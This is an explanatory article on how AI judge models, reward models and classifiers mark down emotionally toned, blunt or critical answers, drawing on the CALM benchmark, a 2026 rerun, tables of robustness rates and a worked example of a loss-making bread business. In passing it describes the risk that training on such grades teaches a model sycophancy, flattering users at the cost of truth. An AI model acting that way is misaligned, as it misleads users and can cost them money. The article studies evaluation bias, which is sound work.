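# How Model Judges Score Blunt, Critical and Negatively Toned Answers

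## What does a model judge do, and what counts as punishing tone?

A model judge is an AI model that grades the answers of other AI models. Companies and researchers use model judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key that a simple program could check. The grades are now used in public leaderboards and in training new models, so it matters what lowers them. An answer might lose points for its tone, because it sounds angry, sad, fearful or blunt, or for its content, because it tells the user something unwelcome. The two are easy to confuse because bad news is often delivered harshly, but an answer can also deliver bad news kindly or flatter the user curtly.

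Three types of model do the grading. An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that receives grading instructions in a prompt and writes its verdict as text. A reward model, called a preference model in older papers, is a language model that gives each answer a single number, with higher numbers for better answers. A typed decision model returns a probability for each option on a fixed list, such as 0.8 for "answer A" and 0.2 for "answer B". Most typed decision models are language models further trained to return probabilities, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), so they may share the biases of LLM judges.

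### One answer or two

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two basic ways of asking a model judge for a verdict. In single-answer grading, the judge reads a question and one answer, writes a short explanation and then gives a rating from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists many variants, including rating scales ranging from 1–3 to 0–100 and pairwise prompts that forbid ties, allow them, or split them into "both good" and "both bad".

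In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten chatbots make 45 pairs per question and a hundred make 4,950. Single-answer grading avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes. The choice of method also affects how a bias against a tone would show up in the results. On a whole-number scale, a slight bias against curt answers can disappear in rounding, so that the curt and gentler versions of an answer both get an 8. If ties aren't allowed, pairwise comparison turns the same slight bias into a loss for the curt version, which looks the same as a loss caused by a bad factual error.

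Zheng and colleagues use a pairwise prompt that asks the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The prompt doesn't mention tone, so the judge has no guidance on whether a rude answer should lose to a polite one with the same facts. "Helpfulness" is vague enough to support either decision.

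### How a reward model learns its scores

A reward model scores one answer at a time but is trained on pairs of answers. Developers collect questions, each with two answers and a label showing which one someone preferred. They take a language model, replace its text output with a small layer that produces one number, and train the resulting model until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number.

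The link between the numbers and the preferences is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Its conventional applications, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), assume random pairings, such as matches among the players of a game. Every player has a hidden strength, and the stronger one wins more often but not always. For answers A and B with scores r_A and r_B, the formula reads

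P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If A scores 0.5 higher than the other answer, e^(−0.5) is about 0.61 and 1 / (1 + 0.61) is about 0.62, so A should win about 62% of the comparisons. A gap of zero means each answer should win half the time, and a gap of 2 means the higher-scoring answer should win about 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 3.0 and 2.5 give the same result as scores of 0.5 and 0.0. A reward of 3.0 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another answer's reward.

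For each labelled pair, training minimises a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the preferred answer. Lambert (2025) derives this loss step by step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The loss is about 0.47 if the model already scores the preferred answer 0.5 higher than the other, and about 0.97 if it scores the preferred answer 0.5 lower. Training corrects the scores more strongly in the second case.

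This procedure doesn't record why raters preferred an answer. Suppose that raters see many pairs of answers with equally good facts and pick the warmer one 62% of the time. The best-fitting scores put the warmer answers 0.5 ahead. The resulting reward model is the same whether the raters were swayed by charm or thought that a considerate answer was better.

A language model can also produce the labels. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model reads two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. Training then treats these picks as preferences. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. For tone, this would mean that the quirks of different human raters partly cancel out, whereas a single LLM judge that is biased against blunt answers can apply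 that bias to every label.

### Where the verdicts go

Leaderboards turn the judges' verdicts into rankings. MT-Bench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. An LLM judge grades both replies to each question out of 10, and the chatbot's score is the average of the 160 grades. Other leaderboards count wins in pairwise contests. In both cases, readers see only one figure per system, so they can't tell which answers lost points for an error and which for their tone.

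Developers also use the grades to filter training data. They have a model write several answers to each question (Lambert reports 10 to 30 or more), keep the ones that a reward model scores highest, and train the model further on those. Best-of-N selection also has a reward model score N answers to a question, but it gives the user only the top one and leaves the model unchanged. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that an answer scoring 0.5 below another will still win 38% of comparisons with it, but best-of-N selection never picks it over the higher-scoring answer.

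The grades influence a model most directly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on human preferences when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. Developers first train the language model to follow requests, then fit a reward model to human comparisons of answers. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

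A newer variant replaces the reward model with an LLM judge that uses a rubric, a list of criteria for the question at hand. One rubric that Lambert reprints concerns a museum exhibition about ancient mysteries. Its criteria include exactly five artifacts, engaging language and an air of intrigue. Tone is part of this task, so a judge is right to mark down a flat answer. Whether a lower grade for tone is a fault in the judge therefore depends on what the person who set the task wanted graded.

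### Emotional tone, bluntness and criticism

Lambert illustrates style with two replies to a user panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm reply acknowledges the stress, then suggests one practice run and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. The pair shows the difference in style well, but it would be a poor test of a judge because the advice also differs. If the judge preferred the warm reply, it would be unclear whether the sympathy or the better plan was the reason.

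A cleaner case has to vary manner and content separately. For example, a user might ask for feedback on a plan to deliver boxes of fresh bread to offices. Each box will sell for 12 dollars and cost 14 dollars to make and deliver. The answer can be honest or flattering, and either kind can be warm or blunt.

| | Warm | Blunt |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | "Thank you for sharing this. Please hold off on launching for now: each box sells for 12 dollars and costs 14, so you would lose 2 dollars on every sale. May I suggest raising the price above 14 or bringing the cost below 12?" | "Don't launch yet. Each box sells for 12 dollars and costs 14. You lose 2 dollars on every sale. Raise the price above 14 or get the cost below 12." |
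| **Flattering** | "Thank you for sharing this. Please go ahead and launch: 12 dollars is just the right price, and the plan is excellent. May I suggest changing nothing at all?" | "Launch. 12 dollars is the right price. The plan is excellent. Change nothing." |

Blunt here means direct, without courtesies or softening. The blunt answers are not rude, and they express no feeling. Emotional tone is separate, and the honest answer could express many different emotions while keeping the same figures and advice. An angry version might call it infuriating that anyone would sell a 14-dollar box for 12. A sad one might open with how much it hurts to bring this news, and a fearful one might dread what will become of the user's savings. Emotion usually makes an answer longer, while bluntness usually makes it shorter, so a judge's scores could change with one and not the other.

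Comparing two answers in the same row, or the plain honest answer with its angry version, isolates the tone penalty. The content is the same, so any drop in score or win rate comes from the tone. Controlled tests of emotional tone, such as those by Lukassen and colleagues, use this method by rewriting an answer in another tone and checking whether the judge's verdict changes.

A criticism penalty shows in the columns, where the manner stays fixed and one answer corrects the user while the other approves. A judge that cares only about content should choose warm and blunt versions of the same facts about equally often. But it should choose the honest answer far more often than the flattering one, because the flattering answer is false and would cost the user money. Criticism isn't always right, though. If the boxes had cost 8 dollars, the answer that found fault with the price would be the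 wrong one. A test of criticism therefore needs someone to establish first which answer is right.

Comparing an honest, blunt answer with a flattering, warm one mixes the penalty for bluntness with the penalty for criticism. Suppose a reward model scores honest answers 1.2 when warm and 0.7 when blunt, and flattering but false ones 1.5 and 1.0 (the numbers are invented). Bluntness lowers the score by 0.5 whether the answer is honest or flattering, and criticism lowers it by 0.3 in either tone. The honest, blunt answer therefore scores 0.8 below the flattering, warm one and wins only about 31% of the time. Someone who saw only this comparison might conclude that the judge strongly favours flattery, though most of the gap comes from tone. If the tones are swapped, the honest answer wins about 55% of the time and the same judge seems to favour honesty slightly, even though it scores the flattering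 answer higher whenever the two share a tone.

The two penalties call for different responses from someone who relies on the grades. Suppose a small-business adviser picks a chatbot from a leaderboard. If the judge behind it has only a tone penalty, the adviser may pass over a system that gives sound advice in a brusque voice. That is a loss, but the system's maker can often repair it by asking the system to be gentler, and some clients would have minded the brusqueness anyway. If the judge has a criticism penalty, the top systems may be those that approve of the bread plan, and politer wording won't help a client who follows the plan and loses 2 dollars a box. A developer who trains on such grades also risks teaching the model sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or sound judgment.

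## Do judges mark down the same answer when it sounds angry, sad or fearful?

The standard test for a tone penalty comes from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found a large penalty in five of six LLM judges. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) kept only 24% of its original verdicts when an angry version replaced the better of two correct answers, compared with 99% when an angry version replaced the worse one.

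The test is part of CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), a benchmark that covers twelve possible biases, such as favouring longer answers or trusting fake citations. Its first version, *Justice or Prejudice?*, came out in October 2024 with the same figures for tone. Lukassen and colleagues have since rerun its tests on judges from 2026, and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) includes CALM among eleven benchmarks for new judges.

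### From question to verdict

All the questions have a definite answer that stays the same in any tone. Ye and colleagues list 150 school maths word problems from GSM8K, 150 harder competition problems from MATH, and 200 multiple-choice school questions from ScienceQA. One asks what a tutor who charges 10 dollars an hour earns for 5 hours in the first week and 8 in the second, and the answer is 130 dollars.

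For each question, GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model, received the official answer and wrote two new ones. The prompt called for both to be accurate, complete and about equally long. The better answer also had to be coherent, clear and satisfying for the user, while the worse one had to lack those qualities. If GPT-4-Turbo followed the prompt, the researchers know which answer is better without using human graders. Both answers are supposed to be correct, so the better one is ahead only in how well it explains. If a change in tone makes a judge prefer the worse answer, tone has outweighed clarity and coherence. The test doesn't show whether tone would also outweigh a factual error.

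GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote one of the two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep the content, conclusion and length. With four tones for each answer, there were eight rewrites per question. (The method description mentions only rewrites of the better answer, but the results cover both.) The rewrites can be melodramatic. Ye and colleagues illustrate the bias with a frustrated comparison of 3.11 and 3.8 that laments the cruelty of reality. Few chatbots would answer an arithmetic question like that, so the test measures how judges react to strong emotion but not how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

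Five students with experience in language processing checked the rewrites. By majority vote, they found that at least 98.4% of the rewrites in every combination of tone and answer had the intended tone and kept the essential information. They also looked for accidentally introduced biases and found none in 93.0% to 97.4% of cases. GPT-4-Turbo therefore probably didn't often fail to produce the tone or drop the main facts, though an answer can keep its facts and still become harder to follow.

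Finally, each judge read the question and both answers, wrote a short explanation and chose a winner. The six judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo (which the study calls ChatGPT), GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, GLM-4 from Zhipu AI and Qwen2-72B from Alibaba. CALM adapts the pairwise prompt from Zheng and colleagues, keeping the same six criteria but not allowing ties. Both prompts include instructions to ignore order, length and names, but neither mentions tone, so a judge that rejects an answer for sounding angry doesn't break any specific instruction.

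### Counting changed verdicts

Each judge gave three verdicts per test. It judged the original pair, judged the same pair a second time, and judged the pair with one answer rewritten. If y_i is the first verdict on pair i, y_i,rand the verdict on the unchanged repeat, ŷ_i the verdict after the rewrite and N the number of pairs, then Ye and colleagues define two measures:

RR = (1/N) × Σ I(y_i = ŷ_i)

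CR = (1/N) × Σ I(y_i = y_i,rand)

The symbol I(…) equals 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they don't, so each formula gives the share of matching verdicts. The robustness rate (RR) is the share that stays the same after the rewrite. The consistency rate (CR) is the share that stays the same when the judge gets an identical prompt again. CR is needed because language models usually generate text with some randomness, and a judge whose verdicts vary on identical prompts would have a low RR even if tone didn't affect its verdicts.

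Very few verdicts on these questions changed by chance. CR was 0.970 for GLM-4 and at least 0.990 for the other five judges. The excess, CR minus RR, is the share of verdicts that changed after the rewrite beyond those expected to change by chance. If a judge repeats 99 of 100 verdicts on unchanged prompts but keeps 70 after a rewrite, the excess is 0.29.

A serious limitation of RR is that it counts a changed verdict the same way whether the judge moved towards the rewritten answer or away from it. A low RR therefore shows that tone affects the judge's verdicts, but finding the direction requires comparing the results for the better and the worse answer.

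### Results by tone and by answer

The table gives RR for each tone on the better answer. For the worse answer, it gives only the lowest and highest RR among the four tones, because the values are close.

| Judge | Better answer cheerful | Better answer sad | Better answer angry | Better answer fearful | Worse answer, any tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.803 | 0.659 | 0.639 | 0.639 | 0.910–0.946 |
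| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.682 | 0.271 | 0.366 | 0.254 | 0.888–0.921 |
| GPT-4o | 0.727 | 0.343 | 0.243 | 0.355 | 0.970–0.987 |
| GLM-4 | 0.770 | 0.306 | 0.380 | 0.271 | 0.905–0.950 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.609 | 0.259 | 0.256 | 0.260 | 0.970–0.976 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.726 | 0.307 | 0.283 | 0.238 | 0.871–0.929 |

GPT-4o changed about 76 of every 100 verdicts when the better answer was rewritten to sound angry, and about 1 of every 100 when the worse answer was. The pattern in the table fits a penalty for emotional language, which changes the verdict only if the emotional answer was winning before. If emotional language just made judges less consistent, both kinds of rewrite should have changed verdicts, and if judges liked it, the worse answer should often have won after being rewritten.

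The drop is also too large for confusion to explain fully. A judge that chose at random after the rewrite would still agree with its earlier verdict about half the time, giving an RR of about 0.5. When the better answer sounded sad, angry or fearful, five of the six judges had an RR between 0.238 and 0.380. They systematically chose the other answer, which was less clear but had no emotional tone.

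A cheerful tone hurt the better answer less than a negative one did, but it still changed 39% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts and 27% of GPT-4o's. The judges thus penalised emotion in general, and negative emotion much more. Cheerfulness may occasionally have helped the worse answer. For five of the six judges, making that answer cheerful changed more verdicts than any negative tone did, up to 13% for Qwen2-72B. Most of those changes probably favoured the cheerful answer, because a judge that had already rejected an answer could only change its verdict in that answer's favour.

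The results are much better evidence that judges mark down negative emotion than that they mark down one negative emotion more than another. Ye and colleagues conclude that fear has the strongest effect, but the averages over the six judges support this only narrowly, with an RR on the better answer of 0.34 for fear and 0.36 for both sadness and anger. Anger had the strongest effect on GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reacted almost identically to all three.

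### The average that hides the penalty

In their main results, Ye and colleagues give each judge a single RR for emotional tone. GPT-4o's is 0.699, which looks like moderate sensitivity, with about three in ten verdicts changing. The figure is the mean of eight results, four with the tone on the better answer and four with the tone on the worse one:

(0.727 + 0.343 + 0.243 + 0.355 + 0.970 + 0.983 + 0.987 + 0.987) / 8 = 5.595 / 8 ≈ 0.699

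Only the result for a cheerful better answer is close to 0.699. The first four results average 0.417, and the last four average 0.982. The three results for a negative tone on the better answer average 0.314. The same calculation reproduces the published figure for each of the other five judges.

Four of the eight results could hardly have revealed a penalty, because they come from making the worse answer emotional. If a judge already prefers the better answer, making the worse one angry leaves the verdict the same whether the judge penalizes anger heavily or not at all. These results help rule out a preference for emotional answers, but averaging them with the other four roughly halves the apparent penalty. GPT-4o's excess is 0.299 when calculated from the average and 0.755 for an angry rewrite of the better answer.

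Averaging also changes which judge looks worst. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly higher published average RR (0.660) than GPT-4-Turbo (0.653) and Qwen2-72B (0.651). But when the better answer has a negative tone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean RR is 0.258, the lowest of the six judges. Its RR of about 0.97 when the worse answer has the negative tone raises its average. Someone who picked a judge by the published average could therefore choose the one that penalises sad, angry and fearful answers most.

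Nine of CALM's twelve tests use RR. Even in the diluted figures, five of the six judges showed a larger excess for tone than for any of the other eight biases. On the same set of questions, padding the worse answer with redundant sentences changed only about 2% of GPT-4o's verdicts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the padding test rewrites only the worse answer, so a judge that dislikes padding would have no reason to change its verdict. Still, GPT-4o clearly didn't reward longer answers much, while it punished emotional ones heavily.

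### Why the weakest judge changed least

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of OpenAI's three judges, had the highest average, 0.804. A fearful tone on the better answer changed 36% of its verdicts, compared with 64% for GPT-4o and 75% for GPT-4-Turbo. Based on this, Ye and colleagues warn against assuming that the most advanced model is the most reliable judge.

A high RR doesn't show that GPT-3.5 Turbo judges better. A judge can hold steady when an answer sounds angry because it weighs content carefully, or because it barely responds to differences between the answers. In other CALM tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo was often the least stable of the six judges. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, using a different set of questions, it changed 43% of its verdicts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 17%. Fake citations also swayed it more than any other judge.

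The order of the answers may have made GPT-3.5 Turbo look more robust than it is. According to Lukassen and colleagues, CALM's data always puts the better answer first, so a judge that tends to choose the first answer would keep choosing the better one even when it was made to sound angry. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts clearly depend on order, but the published RR doesn't show whether it favoured the first answer or the second, so this explanation is a guess. The fixed order could also distort the other judges' results, making the tone penalty look too small if a judge favours the first answer and too large if it favours the second.

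### 500 questions or 150

It isn't clear how many questions the tone test used. Ye and colleagues list 500 samples for it, the same number as for the padding test, but Lukassen and colleagues found only 150 items for it in the released data. No whole number of verdicts out of 500 or 150 gives GPT-4o's RR of 0.243, so some verdicts were probably missing or unusable. For example, 36 out of 148 would give 0.243.

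Whether the test used 150 or 500 questions hardly matters for the main finding. The margin of error around 0.243 would be about 0.07 in either direction with 150 questions and about 0.04 with 500, so both ranges are far below the 0.987 for an angry worse answer. The number of questions matters more for comparisons between negative tones. GPT-4o's RR was 0.100 lower for anger than for sadness. That gap would be clearly larger than chance with 500 questions, but with 150 it would be borderline, based on a rough calculation that treats the two sets of verdicts as independent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's RRs for the three negative tones differ by at most 0.004, less than one verdict in 150.

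### An angry answer about a dictionary

An example in Ye and colleagues shows a judge's explanation for such a change. The question is whether the word "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter", which mark the first and last entries on the page. Both answers correctly say no. The better one explains in a formal style what guide words are for. The worse one is chatty, compares the guide words to signposts and describes "laughter" as a friend who arrives late to a party.

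Claude 3.5 Sonnet first chose a formal answer over a chatty one. It judged the formal explanation clearer and more educational, and noted that the chatty style might engage some users but confuse others. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote the formal answer in an angry tone. The new version calls the matter common sense, says it isn't rocket science and ends with "Get it right!" Claude still judged this answer more direct and precise than the chatty one. But it called the tone confrontational and condescending, said it might be "off-putting to some users", and chose the chatty answer.

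Claude assessed the chatty answer differently even though it hadn't changed. In the first explanation, Claude said the answer's style might make it harder to understand. In the second, Claude said the style made it engaging and easier to accept, and no longer raised the concern about clarity. Claude called the answer only slightly better, because it was more engaging and approachable. Neither quality is among the prompt's six criteria, although a judge could count both as part of helpfulness. Because the prompt allows no ties, this slight preference counts as a complete reversal.

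The anger in this example is aimed at the user. An answer can also be angry about the situation it describes, as when a business adviser is furious about a supplier's prices, and a reader might react to that differently. CALM's prompt specifies only an angry style, so its result for anger may reflect reactions to insults as well as to the emotion.

Both answers also wrongly claim that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet, when it comes before "lever". Claude noticed the tone but missed this error, calling both answers accurate in both rounds. The error couldn't justify choosing one answer over the other, since they share it, but a careful grader should have caught it.

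Ye and colleagues distinguish explicit biases, which a judge states in its explanation, from implicit ones, which change the verdict without being mentioned. The dictionary verdict shows an explicit bias, because Claude gives the tone as a reason. One example can't show how often judges do this, and a written explanation isn't always a reliable account of what produced a verdict.

Ye and colleagues suggest the affect heuristic, the human tendency to let feelings guide judgements, as a possible cause of the penalty. Language models learn from human writing and might have picked it up there. CALM can't test this idea, because the five students only checked the rewrites and didn't choose between the answers. People judging the same pairs might have rejected the angry answer about the dictionary as often as Claude did, or they might have tolerated the rudeness for the clearer explanation.

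## Do the judges of 2026 still mark down negative tone?

CALM's six judges date from 2024. Newer judges lack some of their faults but still penalize emotional language. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran CALM's tests on five LLM judges from that year. The median judge chose the better of two correct answers 97% of the time with the original wording, but only 30% of the time when the better answer had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

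### Old rewrites, new judges

The five new judges are GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, and Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which had both served as judges in CALM. Every judge received CALM's questions, answers, tone rewrites and grading instructions. One angry rewrite, for example, adds up the prices of two cars correctly but opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Because the rerun reused this material, differences between old and new judges can't come from new test material. But the rerun also has the same weaknesses as the original material, including the possibility that an emotional rewrite is harder to follow.

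CALM always showed the better answer first, so the researchers reran the test with the order shuffled, putting the better answer first in half of the pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo strongly favours the first answer, so the fixed order could have inflated its RR. But shuffling barely changed either judge's average RR for tone, which went from 0.80 to 0.81 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.70 to 0.69 for GPT-4o. The order therefore probably explains little of GPT-3.5 Turbo's apparent robustness.

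In the rerun, Lukassen and colleagues also separate the effect of tone from chance by reporting the excess, E = CR − RR. Ye and colleagues published RR and CR but didn't combine them.

This measure is slightly cautious. Suppose that tone on its own would reverse a share q of the verdicts and chance a share r, where r = 1 − CR. There are only two possible verdicts, so one that both tone and chance reverse ends up where it started. If tone and chance act independently, then

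1 − RR = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r, and therefore E = q(1 − 2r).

For example, if tone reverses 40 of 100 verdicts and chance reverses 5, chance undoes 2 of the 40 reversals and adds 3 among the other 60 verdicts, so 41 verdicts change. Subtracting the 5 gives an excess of 36 instead of 40. The excess can therefore understate the effect of tone but not overstate it, as long as chance reverses verdicts equally often on rewritten and repeated prompts. The 2026 LLM judges repeated at least 97% of their verdicts on these questions, so the understatement is small.

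When judges differ in consistency, the choice of measure affects which ones look more robust. The median typed decision model looks more robust than the median 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven bias tests by RR, but in only three by excess. Most typed decision models almost never change a verdict by chance, which makes them look more robust by RR even when they are just as biased as the LLM judges.

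An excess could still arise by chance, so the researchers ran a permutation test. Most questions have eight tone rewrites and one plain repetition, giving nine verdicts to compare with the original. If tone made no difference, all nine prompts would be equivalent. The researchers therefore used a program to pick one of the nine verdicts at random, treat it as the repetition, and recalculate the excess, 10,000 times over. The p-value is essentially the share of these shuffles that give an excess at least as large as the real one. They also corrected for the large number of tests.

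If a judge always gives the same verdict on a repeated test, even a handful of changed verdicts is statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues therefore count a result as bias only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the excess is above 5 in 100. Among the typed decision models, 81 of 88 combinations of model and test had a significant excess, but only 43 passed this margin. The margin is a judgement call, but the result for tone doesn't depend on it, because the lowest interval for tone among all 15 judges starts at 14 in 100.

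### How much the new judges react

The table gives the excess for tone per 100 verdicts and the share of comparisons in which each judge chose the better answer, before and after that answer became emotional.

| Judge | Excess for tone | Chose better answer, original wording | Chose better answer, emotional wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
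| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

Like CALM's averages, the excess looks moderate because half of the rewrites make the worse answer emotional. In those cases, the 2026 judges chose the better answer 98% or 99% of the time. When the clearer, better answer was the emotional one, GPT-6.1 Sol chose it only 18% of the time.

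GPT-3.5 Turbo was again the least sensitive judge. It was also the only one that noticeably favored an emotional tone. Its share of correct choices fell from 87% to 82% when the worse answer sounded emotional.

Newer models are not consistently more or less sensitive to tone than older ones. GPT-6.1 Sol (95% interval 35 to 41) is clearly more sensitive than GPT-4o (27 to 33). Claude Sonnet 5.5 may be slightly less sensitive than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since it kept 71% of its verdicts over the eight rewrites, compared with 66% for the older model in CALM. But Sonnet 5.5 still rejected the better answer more often than not when that answer sounded emotional.

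Reasoning before the verdict didn't remove the penalty. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash both produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and they had the highest and the second-lowest excess of the five new judges. The researchers set this reasoning to low effort, so longer reasoning might still help.

The next table gives the median RR for each tone when the better answer has that tone, with the lowest and highest judges' values in brackets.

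| Tone of the better answer | 2026 LLM judges | Typed decision models |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.56 (0.45–0.70) | 0.67 (0.49–0.81) |
| Sad | 0.25 (0.21–0.47) | 0.31 (0.04–0.49) |
| Angry | 0.20 (0.09–0.23) | 0.38 (0.21–0.66) |
| Fearful | 0.24 (0.17–0.41) | 0.27 (0.07–0.36) |

CALM's six judges kept a median of 73% of their verdicts when an answer's tone was cheerful, 31% when it was sad, 32% when it was angry and 27% when it was fearful. The five new LLM judges have a lower median for every tone. The difference is largest for cheerfulness, which now changes 44% of the median judge's verdicts, but negative emotion still hurts an answer much more. Anger has the strongest and most uniform effect on the LLM judges, and even the least affected of the five kept only 23% of its verdicts. Anger affects the typed decision models less than sadness or fear does, so no ranking of the negative emotions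 holds for all model judges.

### Position bias has almost gone

Newer judges can lack a bias that older ones had. Swapping the two answers produced an excess of 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for the five LLM judges from 2026. None of those five exceeds the margin for a position bias.

CALM's prompt, which mentions order but not tone, might seem to explain the contrast. But the 2024 judges had the same prompt and showed a strong position bias anyway. The prompt also says to disregard length, yet all five new judges punish padding. When Lukassen and colleagues filled out the better answer with redundant sentences, the median judge's rate of choosing it fell from 97% to 85%. (Politeness towards the judge is a separate matter, and *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) found that it changed the scores of most of eight judges only slightly.)

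Position bias may have been easier to fix than tone bias. An answer is never better because it comes first, so developers can safely train a judge to give the same verdict in both orders. They have less reason to train it to score calm and furious answers alike, since many users would prefer the calm one. The rerun can't confirm this, because the companies don't publish their training data.

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding and made-up citations, but the 2026 judges mark down both. Adding a made-up citation to the better answer lowered the median judge's rate of choosing it from 67% to 31%. Marking down a fake source may be good judgement, but together these results suggest that the new judges prefer plain answers to embellished ones. The penalty for emotion, including cheerfulness, may partly come from the same preference. If so, a blunt answer could avoid the penalty, because bluntness removes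 courtesies without adding emotion. CALM has no blunt rewrites to test this.

### How strongly a typed decision model changes its mind

All eight typed decision models penalised emotional answers, with an excess between 24 and 39. The median model chose the better answer 99% of the time with the original wording and 42% with emotional wording. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Cloudflare's Clef, are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which was also tested as an LLM judge. Both had an excess of 29, compared with 35 for Qwen, so most of the penalty remained after fine-tuning. The penalty matters to anyone considering typed decision models for their price, because they cost about 37 times less per verdict than a 2026 LLM judge.

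Their probabilities also show that the preference for the calmer answer is usually strong, which CALM's forced choices couldn't show. At the median, fear lowered the better answer's probability by 0.58, sadness by 0.56, anger by 0.47 and cheerfulness by 0.29. A fall of 0.56 would take an answer from 0.95, an almost certain win, to 0.39. When the median model received the same prompt twice, its probability moved by only about 0.003.

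Most other biases mainly affect close calls. Outside the tone test and the test with a citation on the better answer, the models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. An emotional tone on the better answer reversed about half of the verdicts above 0.9. Sending only uncertain verdicts to a second judge would therefore catch many errors from other biases but miss many caused by tone.

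Tone can also lower an answer's score without changing the verdict. On about a fifth of the tone prompts, the median model kept its verdict while its probability moved by more than 0.10. An answer that drops from 0.95 to 0.80 still wins the comparison, so RR does not reflect the drop. But if a developer uses the probability as a reward in training, the answer receives a lower reward.

Lukassen and colleagues also replaced the single question about quality with six, one for each criterion in CALM's prompt, but tone still affected the grade for accuracy. The emotional answer's probability of winning on accuracy fell by 0.25 on average, almost as much as on helpfulness (0.26), even though the rewrites are supposed to keep the facts. The fall was smallest for creativity, at 0.14. These averages include rewrites of the worse answer, which hardly changed the probabilities in the main test, so the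 fall for the better answer is probably about twice as large.

### Grading one answer at a time

All the evidence so far comes from forced choices between two answers. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six judges grade single answers from 1 to 10, as a telecom company might do to check its support chatbot. Three judges were general LLMs (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), and three were smaller models trained specifically for grading.

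The test started from 50 plain answers that had received high grades. For each answer, GPT-4o wrote 11 altered versions, each with a different feature that might sway a judge. One version had an emotional or polite tone, and others added padding, an authoritative reference or a factual error. Gao and colleagues suspected that judges might prefer an agreeable answer to a neutral or blunt one with the same facts.

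Almost all types of altered answer scored lower on average than the plain ones. GPT-4o gave the plain answers an average of 9.12, the padded ones 8.78 and those with a factual error 4.00. The researchers class both tone and padding as subtle, or "implicit", features, and report that judges reacted less to these than to explicit features like references. They plot the scores for tone but don't discuss them separately. If tone has a similar effect to padding, it lowers an answer's score by a few tenths of a point, a far milder effect than the reversals in pairwise tests.

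But the study's design made a small effect likely. An altered answer entered the test only if a GPT-4o judge gave it at least 9, and GPT-4o revised the ones that fell short. This would remove the answers whose tone lowered their scores most. The filter can't have worked exactly as described, though, because GPT-4o later gave the answers with factual errors an average of 4.00. Perhaps the filter used a more lenient prompt. The plain answers also averaged above 9 already, so a warm tone had little room to raise scores. The study is therefore weak evidence about tone, though it suggests that the large effects in CALM may not carry over to single grades.

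One of the specialised judges, JudgeLM, sometimes favoured the altered style. Gao and colleagues trained one copy of a small language model on 10 plain answers and another on 10 altered ones, then had judges grade what each copy wrote. The GPT-4o judge gave the copy trained on plain answers a higher average score (8.85 to 8.26), while JudgeLM gave the copy trained on altered answers a higher one (8.70 to 8.41). The researchers picked the altered answers for their high scores, not their tone, so the result shows only that judges can reward different styles.

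### Confident and cautious papers

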